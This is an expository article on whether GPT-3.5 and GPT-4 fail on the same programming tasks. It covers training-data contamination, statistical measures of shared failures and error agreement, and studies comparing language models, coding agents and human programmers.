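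For example, suppose k is 0.1 and the left-hand side is 2 for a small model. For a model with 1,000 times the computing power, the left-hand side would be 2 × 1,000^(−0.1), or about 1. The geometric mean of the pass rates would rise from about 14%, which is exp(−2), to about 37%, which is exp(−1).

The formula does not work for a problem that a model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Very low pass rates are also hard to measure, since a model may need thousands of attempts to succeed once. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model could solve at least once, given enough attempts, and left out the 15 hardest. This made the forecast possible but removed the problems that would give the best evidence on whether the hardest tasks stay hard.

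OpenAI made a separate prediction for each of the six difficulty groups covering the other 149 problems. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This is good evidence that difficulty for small models helps predict difficulty for a much larger one, but it doesn't quite show that the order stayed the same. If models had been improving faster on one group of problems than on another, OpenAI could have correctly predicted that the two groups would switch order. A group's average can also follow a smooth curve while performance on individual problems within it rises or falls. OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem occasionally gets worse as models grow.

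### Problems the models may have seen before

Contamination could make the order of difficulty carry over from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 even if the models had little else in common, because the order would reflect what was on the internet when their training data ended in September 2021. A problem published before then could be easy for both models because its solution was in their training data, and a later problem could be hard for both because its solution was not.

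On LeetCode, a problem's age could affect the models' success more than its difficulty label does. GPT-4 solved 47% of the older hard problems but 32% of the newer medium ones, and GPT-3.5 solved 29% and 14%, respectively. Human submissions succeeded about 45% of the time in both groups.

This may also help explain why GPT-3.5's LeetCode scores vary so much between studies. *Evaluating ChatGPT-3.5 Efficiency in Solving Coding Problems of Different Complexity Levels* (2024) reports that gpt-3.5-turbo solved 92% of easy problems, 79% of medium ones and 51% of hard ones in a set of 1,475. In OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 solved 29%, 10% and 0%. The studies used different problems and possibly different versions of the model, so age may not be the only cause. In both, the model did best on easy problems and worst on hard ones.

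Arefin and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by removing the examples and constraints from 673 problems. On older problems, GPT-3.5 still solved 55% and GPT-4 64%, about the same as with the full instructions. On newer problems, GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 13% to 10% and GPT-4's from 26% to 19%. These results are consistent with memorisation, because a model that has memorised a solution doesn't need the full question. But a model could also guess the missing details of a familiar type of problem, and the researchers thought both were probably happening.

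Codeforces allows a larger comparison because it has published new problems regularly for years. In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314 on about 6,700 problems from before the September 2021 cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They scored each program by the share of test cases it passed, which is more generous than requiring it to pass them all. GPT-3.5's score fell from 27% on the older problems to 13% on the newer ones, while GPT-4's fell from 37% to 16%, which reduced its lead from ten percentage points to three.

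The newer problems do not seem to have been harder for people. Roberts and colleagues found similar mixes of difficulty ratings and problem types before and after the cutoff. Their statistical test seems to have used proportions instead of problem counts, which would make it very unlikely to detect a difference, but their plots of the two periods also look alike.

They then counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For problems from before the cutoff, the odds of passing a test rose by about 4% for GPT-4 and 2% for GPT-3.5 each time the number of mentions increased by a factor of about 2.7. For problems from after the cutoff, neither model showed a statistically significant relationship. This is what you would expect if the models had learned some of the older solutions from GitHub.

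The analysis treated every test case as a separate trial, even though one mistake can make a program fail dozens of tests at once. This makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

On problems from after the cutoff, whose solutions the models were unlikely to have seen, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still did worse when people found the problem harder. Doubling a problem's Codeforces rating multiplied GPT-4's odds of passing a test by about 0.18 before the cutoff and 0.33 after it. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.22 and 0.36. When the hidden tests were excluded, leaving only the public example tests, difficulty had no clear effect on either model's results after the cutoff.

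Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, found an even sharper drop on Codeforces when they required programs to pass every test. They did not test GPT-3.5. The table shows how gpt-4-0613 did with one attempt per problem at temperature 0.

| Codeforces rating | GPT-4, problems up to September 2021 | GPT-4, later problems |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 81.4% | 11.7% |
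| 1200–1600 | 43.7% | 0% |
| 1700–2400 | 11.4% | 0% |

On problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's success closely followed the human difficulty ratings, with a correlation of −0.97. On newer problems, it did about as well on the easiest group as it had on the hardest group of older ones. It scored zero on two of the three newer groups, so these results couldn't show which of the two was harder. With five attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4 solved 20% of the easiest newer problems at least once, 3% of the middle group and 1% of the hardest, the same order as before.

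OpenAI checked for contamination by searching GPT-4's training data for 50-character extracts from test problems. It found 25% of HumanEval's problems but none of its LeetCode or Codeforces problems. Leaving out the HumanEval problems it found lowered GPT-4's score only from 67.0% to 65.6%. If the check was reliable, contamination does not explain the pattern in OpenAI's LeetCode results. But the search could miss reworded problems, and OpenAI generally searched for questions, not answers.

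Contamination could explain some of the shared failure on LeetCode. When Arefin and colleagues' older and newer problems are combined, both models failed on the same 43% or so, or 41% after the correction to the Venn diagrams. If the models' failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 30%. It rises to 33% when calculated separately for older and newer problems, and to 36% when the problems are also separated by difficulty label. A problem's date and label therefore account for a sizeable part of the overlap, but not all of it.

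Contamination could explain more of the overlap on older problems than on newer ones, since the internet has many more solutions to some problems than to others. GPT-3.5 solved 32 of the newer problems. If the two models' results had been independent within each difficulty label, GPT-4 would have failed about 18 of those 32, but it failed between 5 and 7. Familiarity may have helped both models here too, because a new problem can closely resemble an old one. Even so, the newer problems are the best evidence that the overlap came from more than both models remembering the same solutions.

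### When both models fail everything

Some collections don't provide useful evidence because both models found them too hard. Roberts and colleagues also used Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. They asked the models for the final answer directly, without code, so this was not really a coding test. Both models answered some of the older puzzles correctly, but neither got any of the 73 newer ones right. When both models fail every puzzle, their failures would overlap completely even by chance, so the result can't show whether they find the same puzzles harder than others.

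The USA Computing Olympiad, a contest for school students, was nearly as difficult for them. Shi, Tang and colleagues tested later versions of both models, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-1106-preview, on 307 problems in four tiers in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024). In bronze, the easiest tier, GPT-3.5 had an average pass rate of 1.5% and GPT-4 had 19.1%. In silver, GPT-3.5 fell to zero and GPT-4 to 3.1%. GPT-4 solved almost nothing in gold, and neither model solved anything in platinum. Both also failed all 36 problems published after their training cutoffs, although the researchers noted that the contest gets harder every year.

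Shi and colleagues then took 15 problems that neither model had solved with any of their methods, which included showing the model similar solved problems and letting it revise its work. A person who knew the solution gave each model general hints, such as that it was using the wrong algorithm, but was not allowed to supply a specific fix. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15, often after only a few hints, while GPT-3.5 solved none and often made changes unrelated to the hint. Pass rates had not shown this difference because both models had failed all 15 problems without the hints.

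## How to test whether two models fail in similar ways

To test whether two models fail in similar ways, you count the tasks both fail, allow for tasks that nearly any model would fail, compare the mistakes themselves, and check how much of the result is due to chance.

Much of the mathematics for testing whether models fail in similar ways comes from work on software safety. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. This works well only if the versions rarely fail together, so researchers developed ways to analyse shared failures. The same methods apply to programs written by models.

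### Counting the shared failures

The Python course is a small example. The table uses the scores Savelka and colleagues published for the 30 tasks they attempted, and counts a first submission as a success only if it earned full marks.

| | GPT-4 succeeded | GPT-4 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 succeeded | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 failed | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 30 |

If the failures were independent, the models would be expected to share 19 × 12 / 30 = 7.6 of them. They shared 12.

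To see how surprising that is, keep GPT-3.5's 19 failures where they are and scatter GPT-4's 12 at random over the 30 tasks. The number that land on GPT-3.5's failures follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use it to compare which test cases two programs fail, and it works equally well for whole tasks. If models A and B fail F_A and F_B of T tasks and share O failures, then

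E = F_A × F_B / T

Var = F_A × F_B × (T − F_A) × (T − F_B) / (T² × (T − 1))

Z = (O − E) / √Var.

E is the expected number of shared failures, Var is the variance of the number of shared failures, and Z is how many standard deviations the actual number lies above E. Here the variance is 1.73 and Z is about 3.35. The exact probability that all 12 tasks GPT-4 failed would, by chance, be ones GPT-3.5 also failed is about 1 in 1,700.

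Z measures the strength of the evidence, and it grows with the number of tasks. With 300 tasks in the same proportions, it would be almost 11. The strength of the relationship itself is better measured by φ (phi), the ordinary correlation between two lists of passes and failures:

φ = (O/T − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the two failure rates. For the course, φ is 0.62.

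That is the highest value these totals allow, even though it looks moderate. GPT-4 failed only 12 tasks, so the models could not share more than 12 failures, and φ can reach 1 only if both models fail equally often. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) therefore divides a positive φ by its maximum, which you get by replacing O/T in the formula with the smaller of the two failure rates. For the course, the result is 1, because GPT-3.5 failed every task that GPT-4 failed.

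The result depends on what counts as a failure. If a pass requires full marks, GPT-3.5's 38 out of 40 on one task counts as a failure, just as a zero would. If half marks are enough to pass, the models still share more failures than expected by chance (6 versus 3.0), and φ is 0.47 out of a possible 0.63. But the overlap is no longer complete, because GPT-4 fails the Word task and GPT-3.5 passes it.

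A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the 30 tasks as unrelated. Tasks in the same project share a topic and a scenario, so one obstacle can cause several failures. In project 5, for example, both models lacked the students' debugging and testing tools and failed all four attempted tasks, so these failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

One way to allow for this is to scatter GPT-4's failures only within the project where they occurred. The expected number of shared failures then rises from 7.6 to 10.7. In six of the eight projects, the overlap could not have been any different, because GPT-3.5 failed every attempted task or GPT-4 failed none. Only projects 2 and 4 provide any evidence about tasks within a project:

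- In project 2, GPT-3.5 failed three of the four tasks and GPT-4 failed two of those three. The probability of both GPT-4 failures landing there by chance is 1/2.
- In project 4, each model failed one of the six tasks, and it was the same one. The probability of that is 1/6.

The combined probability is 1 in 12. The course is therefore fairly good evidence that the same projects were hard for both models, but weak evidence that the same tasks within a project were hard for both.

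### Allowing for tasks that are hard for everyone

Programs written by people working separately still tend to fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program and ran all the versions on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*).

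In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined a population of programmers and asked what share would write a program that fails on a given input. Their explanation was that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who never communicate will tend to write programs that fail on the same ones.

A language model fits this description well if its temperature is above 0, because each attempt is a random draw from all the programs it might write. Let a be model A's failure rate on a particular task and b be model B's. If the models run separately, neither attempt affects the other, so the probability that both fail that task is a × b. Averaged over all tasks, this becomes

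P(both fail) = E[a × b] = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

E means the average over tasks, so E[a] × E[b] is the chance overlap. The covariance, Cov(a, b), measures whether the two failure rates tend to be high on the same tasks. It is the average of (a − E[a]) × (b − E[b]), which expands to E[a × b] − E[a] × E[b], the true overlap minus the chance overlap.

Eckhardt and Lee considered programs from a single population, so a and b are equal and the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. They proved that such programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written using different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance can be negative and the programs can fail together less often than if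 they failed independently.

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, with these failure rates:

| Tasks | Model A fails | Model B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Hard half | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

If failures were independent across all tasks, both models would fail on 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 of them, but both fail on 0.25. The difference of 0.075 is the covariance. With 100 tasks, the expected results would give a Z of about 3.1, even though the failures are independent within each half of the tasks.

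The overlap arises because A's failure is evidence that the task is hard. If you know only that A failed, there is an 80% chance that the task came from the hard half, which raises the probability that B fails from 35% to 50%. If B's two failure rates were swapped, so that it failed more often on the half where A usually succeeds, the two models would fail together on only 10% of tasks.

The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of the inputs cause no failures and the rest vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.003% of the time, but they fail together 0.37% of the time, roughly 110 times as often.

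An overlap above chance is therefore weak evidence by itself that the models fail in similar ways. A better test is to group tasks of similar difficulty, for example by LeetCode's difficulty labels, and check whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share more failures within each group than they would by chance. If the groups are too broad, some tasks in each will still be harder than others, and those differences will cause some of the remaining overlap.

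Human labels are a poor guide to which tasks are hard for models, so it would be better to group the tasks by how many models in a separate panel failed them. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share no more failures within these groups than expected by chance, the causes of their shared failures are probably common to most language models. If they share more, they have something in common that the panel lacks.

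The panel should exclude the two models being tested. Grouping tasks by GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's own failure rates would remove the overlap you want to explain. If every combination of the two rates had its own group, no excess overlap could remain, because separately run models fail independently once both rates are fixed.

### Comparing the mistakes

To tell whether two models get a task wrong in the same way, you need to compare several aspects of their programs, because pass rates cannot show this.

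The easiest thing to compare is which tests each program fails. Nogueira and colleagues apply the hypergeometric formula within a single problem, so T becomes the number of tests. Suppose there are 20 tests and each program fails 5. If the failures were unrelated, the programs would share 1.25 of them on average. If both programs fail the same 5, Z is about 4.4.

This comparison has the same weakness as before, because some tests are harder than others. Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem by analysing ordinary inputs separately from edge cases, such as an empty list or the largest number allowed. The comparison also can't include programs that crash immediately, because a program that fails every test automatically shares all of the other program's failures.

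Two programs can also fail the same test with different outputs. If the right answer is 3, one might return 2 and the other an error message. Eckhardt and Lee distinguished identical wrong outputs from different ones but counted both as coincident errors, since either could make a safety system fail. A test of whether two models make the same mistakes has to count identical and different wrong outputs separately.

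The simplest measure is how often two models agree when both are wrong:

agreement when both are wrong = cases with the same wrong answer / cases where both are wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of large collections of existing results, measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. A program's output has no fixed list of options, so random agreement should be close to zero. But some mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step early, are far more likely than others, and two unrelated models could easily both make them.

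Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use other models to set a baseline for how often two models give the same wrong answer. For each question, they calculate how often two wrong answers drawn from the rest of their models would match. They count a pair of models as unusually similar only if it shares more wrong answers than this baseline and the pair's own error rates predict.

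They also separate failing together from making the same mistake. Among cases where at least one model is wrong,

share with the same wrong answer = share where both are wrong × agreement when both are wrong.

Of the 19 tasks in the course that at least one model failed, both failed 12, so the first factor is 12/19, or 63%. The second factor, the share of those 12 tasks on which the models made the same mistake, cannot be calculated from the published scores. If it were 50%, the models would have made the same mistake on 6 of the 19 tasks, or 32%.

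Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a single score that adjusts for accuracy. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of tasks on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A k of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 is the maximum. For the course, c_obs is 23/30, c_exp is 0.47, and k is about 0.56.

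Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), keeps the same formula but counts agreement only when the answers match. For multiple-choice questions, it also uses the probability each model gives to each option:

- **Observed agreement:** For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the results. Then average over all questions.
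- **Expected agreement:** If every question has n options, this is p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (n − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right answer. The division by n − 1 assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

For open-ended answers, Goel and colleagues recommend a simpler version, in which observed agreement is the share of answers that match exactly and expected agreement is the product of the two models' accuracies. Expected agreement only needs to count correct answers because unrelated models would almost never produce the same wrong answer by chance.

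For code, a sensible approach is to count two programs as matching if they produce the same outputs on every test, even if they are written differently. In the course, the expected agreement would be 11/30 × 18/30 = 0.22. The score would be 0.19 if none of the 12 shared failures involved the same mistake, and 0.70 if all of them did. The published scores are compatible with any value in that range, so they leave failure similarity largely unknown.

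The score would be above zero even if the models made no matching mistakes, because they also succeeded together more often than expected (11 tasks instead of 6.6). A study should therefore report how often the models agree when both are wrong, alongside any combined score.

Adjusting for accuracy also doesn't adjust for task difficulty. In the example with easy and hard halves, error consistency is 0.30, even though the models are alike only in doing worse on the hard half. Comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with other pairs of similar accuracy on the same tasks would show how unusual their error consistency is.

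Matching outputs still only suggest a shared cause. Two programs might both return an empty list, one because it misread the file and the other because it filtered out every row. The same mistake can also produce different outputs. If two programs both overlook a rule about ties, one might return the first tied item and the other the last, causing them to fail different tests.

Someone therefore has to read at least some of the code, which is why Nogueira and colleagues include a manual check. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeat the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI agents. They save every input that makes a program fail, along with the parts of the output that are wrong. This lets them trace failures to particular conditions in the instructions, some of which are ambiguous.

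In the quiz part of their study, Savelka and colleagues examined the 67 questions containing code that GPT-4 answered incorrectly and classified the mistakes by cause. They attributed 19 to reasoning that required several steps. In another 13, GPT-4 seemed to respond to what the code was meant to do instead of what it did. For example, it treated a disabled line as active. They did not classify GPT-3.5's mistakes in the same way, so the results cannot show whether the two models went wrong for the same reasons. In a direct comparison, the people classifying the mistakes should not know which model made them, since they might otherwise see the similarities they expect.

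### How much is luck

A single attempt can be misleading. When the researchers raised the temperature, GPT-4 got 8 of the same 67 quiz questions right, and its answers to another 14 were inconsistent. About a third of its original mistakes might therefore have come out differently on another try.

You can estimate how often a language model fails each task by giving it the same task repeatedly. Littlewood and colleagues considered this impractical for human programmers, because it would take many separately written versions of the same program. Tieman and Markou collect five answers per question from each model and compare every answer from one model with every answer from the other, which gives up to 25 pairs per question.

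Repeated attempts also show how similar a model is to itself, which is the natural standard for judging how similar it is to another model. Here is what single attempts would show, on average, in the example with easy and hard halves:

| Attempts compared | Both fail | Chance overlap | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A with model A | 0.340 | 0.250 | 0.360 |
| Model B with model B | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.275 |
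| Model A with model B | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.315 |

The correlation between the two models is only 0.315, but that is about as high as the correlation between two runs of the same model, which is 0.360 for model A and 0.275 for model B.

Charles Spearman published a standard correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB),

where r_AB is the correlation between the models, and r_AA and r_BB are each model's correlation with a second run of itself. In the example, this is 0.315 / √(0.360 × 0.275), or about 1. That is the right answer, since both models fail more often on exactly the same half of the tasks.

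We can't apply the correction to the course data because the study reports only one run per model. The two models' scores on the 30 tasks had a correlation of about 0.62. If each model's scores correlated at 0.8 with those from a second run, the corrected figure would be about 0.78. But with so few tasks, all three correlations would be uncertain, and the corrected figure can even exceed 1.

A fair test needs several wordings of each task as well as several attempts. Running a model twice at temperature 0 will make its scores look almost perfectly reliable, even if it succeeded or failed because of a quirk in the wording.

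Differences between prompts can also make separate attempts look related. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined groups of numerical estimates that a model produced in a single run. When the researchers allowed for both the question and the run, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032). When they allowed only for the question, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, because different runs had used different versions of the prompt.

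Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 different prompts, which may explain some of the differences in their results. Giving both models the same set of wordings would remove that problem. Comparing results across wordings would then show which shared failures depend on how the prompt is worded.

Two runs of GPT-4 also provide a baseline for comparing mistakes. Suppose GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the same wrong output in 35% of the cases where both were wrong. That would be a close resemblance if two runs of GPT-4 matched in 40% of such cases, but a fairly distant one if they matched in 90%.

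More attempts can't make up for too few tasks. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks give better estimates for those 30 but add no information about other tasks. To calculate the uncertainty, a researcher should repeatedly draw a random sample of whole tasks, or of whole projects if the tasks come in projects, and measure how much the result changes.

### A study that would settle the question

A decisive comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would need:

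- **Several hundred new tasks.** They should date from after the models' training cutoff and come from many unrelated sources. Many should be easy enough for GPT-3.5 to solve sometimes. People should check that the instructions are clear and that the tests accept any sound solution.
- **The same conditions for both models.** The March 2023 versions, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, are both chat models and could receive identical prompts. Each should make about ten attempts at every task, spread over several wordings, at a temperature above 0.
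- **A panel of other models.** Some should come from other companies, and some pairs should have accuracies close to those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Programmers attempting the same tasks would show which ones are hard for people too.
- **Saved programs and outputs.** Researchers could then compare failed tests and wrong outputs automatically and classify a sample of the mistakes by hand.

The number of tasks matters most for comparing mistakes, because only tasks that both models fail can be used. With 12 shared failures, an agreement rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. With 90, the margin would be about 10 points.

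The main result would be how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare with the other pairs. If the corrected correlation were close to 1 for them and for every other pair, the order of difficulty would have carried over for reasons that apply to models in general. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also made the same mistakes much more often than other pairs of similar accuracy, that would be good evidence of a resemblance specific to these two models. If they failed the same tasks but made different mistakes, the conclusion that they work in much the same way would lose most of its support.

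Outside researchers can't run this study in full because both models have been shut down. But they can run programs the models already wrote on new tests, so any collection with several saved attempts by both models at the same tasks could provide most of the comparison.

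## What failure-overlap tests have found among language models

Language models tend to fail on the same things, even when different companies built them. Failures overlap more between two programs from one model than between programs from two models, but most of the overlap remains when the models differ. People who write the same program separately also share failures. Shared failures between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would therefore not be enough to set them apart from other pairs of models.

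### Twelve models on the same programming problems

Nogueira and colleagues published the most thorough test on code in July 2026. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote programs for 224 contest-style problems in Python, Java, C, C++ and Rust. The three prompts were a plain instruction, one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced about 200,000 programs.

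The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test. The overlap figures therefore come from the remaining 19%, which handled simple inputs but failed on others. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases.

For each problem, the researchers compared which tests pairs of programs failed. Shared failures exceeded chance by an average of 2.04 standard deviations (Z) on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. About 66% of pairs were significantly above chance on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases.

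An average Z of 2.04 is fairly high, because Z can't exceed 3 with only ten tests. It corresponds to a correlation (φ) of about 0.68. For the edge cases, Z rises to 3.39 but φ is only slightly higher, at roughly 0.77. Most of the rise in Z therefore comes from having more tests per problem, and only a little from failures being more strongly correlated.

The choice of model affected the overlap most. Z was 0.36 higher for two programs from the same model than for programs from different models, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Using the same kind of prompt changed Z by only 0.03. The pair of models with the least overlap was GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a Z of 0.80. The pair with the most was Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with a Z of 2.40. Stronger models generally overlapped less with other models, though a strong model's own programs still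 tended to fail on the same tests.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much this overlap limits the benefit of running several programs and taking the majority answer. Voting corrects one program's mistake as long as most of the others get that test right. On their measure, reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five, which was 43% and 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were only 27% and 24%. The most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone.

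Some of the shortfall from the calculated gain would occur with any group of programmers, because the calculation assumes that all tests within a problem are equally hard. For example, programs from a single model failed together the most, even though each was a separate attempt, because the same inputs were hard for that model every time.

### Different failures with the same cause

The researchers also examined roughly 650 faulty programs from 15 problems and found that even programs that failed different tests often contained the same mistake. In one problem, the programs had to determine how values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Two models wrote half of these programs.

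On another problem, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs because they repeated a calculation step by step instead of using a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models never made this mistake.

Comparing failed tests can therefore understate how alike the mistakes are. But 12 of the 15 problems had especially high or low overlap, so they don't show how often mistakes share a cause overall.

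### What the choice of problems leaves out

Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 problems and removed 824 as too hard, 342 as too easy, 255 as too short and six because they had more than one right answer. They judged difficulty using an existing set of programs written by six models. A problem counted as too hard if fewer than half of those programs passed at least a third of the tests, and too easy if more than half passed at least 95%.

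Removing the problems that both models always solve or always fail can greatly change the result when researchers count whole problems. Suppose two models attempt 300 problems. Both always solve 100 of them and always fail another 100. On the remaining 100, each fails half the time, independently of the other. Over all 300 problems they share 125 failures, compared with 75 expected by chance, and φ is 0.67. On the middle 100 alone they share 25 failures, as expected by chance, and φ is 0.

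Nogueira and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing tests within each problem, so differences in difficulty between problems could not inflate their overlap figures. However, their results apply only to problems of medium difficulty. The 824 hard problems they removed would have been the best ones for checking whether a newer model still fails where an older one did.

The tests included an older and a newer model from the same company, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper gives no overlap figure for that pair, but somebody could calculate it from the public programs and test results. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 apparently had the highest overlap of any two models. If so, Claude 3 Haiku's failures matched those of another company's model at least as closely as those of its own successor.

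### The same experiment with people and with coding agents

Failures also overlap among programs written by people, as in the 1986 experiment Knight and Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the main trial of a million tests.

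Forty years later, Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models between them. The agents wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

| | People, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main trial | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that failed at least once | 21 | 21 |
| Tests that two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
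| Expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

Of the students' 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. Even so, the programs failed together about ten times as often as independent programs would have. Programs from one university often failed on the same tests as programs from the other, so a shared university does not explain the overlap.

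Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first also failed.

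Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Another possibility was that testing catches unusual mistakes more easily and leaves the common ones. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Others had made errors that seemed different but still caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases were difficult in several parts of the program.

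The agents' failures were much more concentrated. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, and 5,452 of the 17,296 groups failed at least once. Exactly that total would result if 18 programs all failed the same 419 tests and two others both failed the remaining ten. The 5,406 groups with at least two of the 18 programs would fail, as would the 46 groups that included both of the others.

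By this count, 18 of the agents' programs failed together on almost every test that more than one of them failed, while no more than eight of the students' programs failed the same test. Counting every pair of programs that failed together on each test gives about 4,550 pairs for the students and about 64,000 for the agents. Independent failures would have produced roughly 120 in each experiment.

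The main cause was probably a single geometry mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agent systems.

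Voting did little to correct this mistake. About 38% of single programs failed the 419 tests, and so did 31% of the groups of three. Ron and colleagues are more positive about voting because the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But more than half of that first average came from one program with 10,469 failures.

The two experiments show that shared failures aren't unique to language models. The agents failed more uniformly than the students, which may mean that models resemble each other more than people do. But the comparison covers only one mistake on one problem, so it is weak evidence about coding in general.

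### Matching wrong answers on multiple-choice questions

Most of the other evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to check whether two models gave the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used the results of two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
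| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer more often than if they had picked wrong answers at random. This held for every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and their errors were again correlated.

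They then estimated which features made two models agree on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, but when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 13 points higher. The same difference in accuracy added about 5 points on Hugging Face.

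When two of Meta's Llama models, one from the 3.1 series and one from the 3.2 series, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. The newer one can also process images and seems to be based on the older one, so comparing them is more like comparing a model with a modified copy than comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed even more often when both were wrong, 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

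The agreement expected from random wrong answers is a low standard for comparison, because unrelated models may all choose the same especially tempting option. The paper acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike and doesn't account for some questions being harder than others.

Goel and colleagues examined 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

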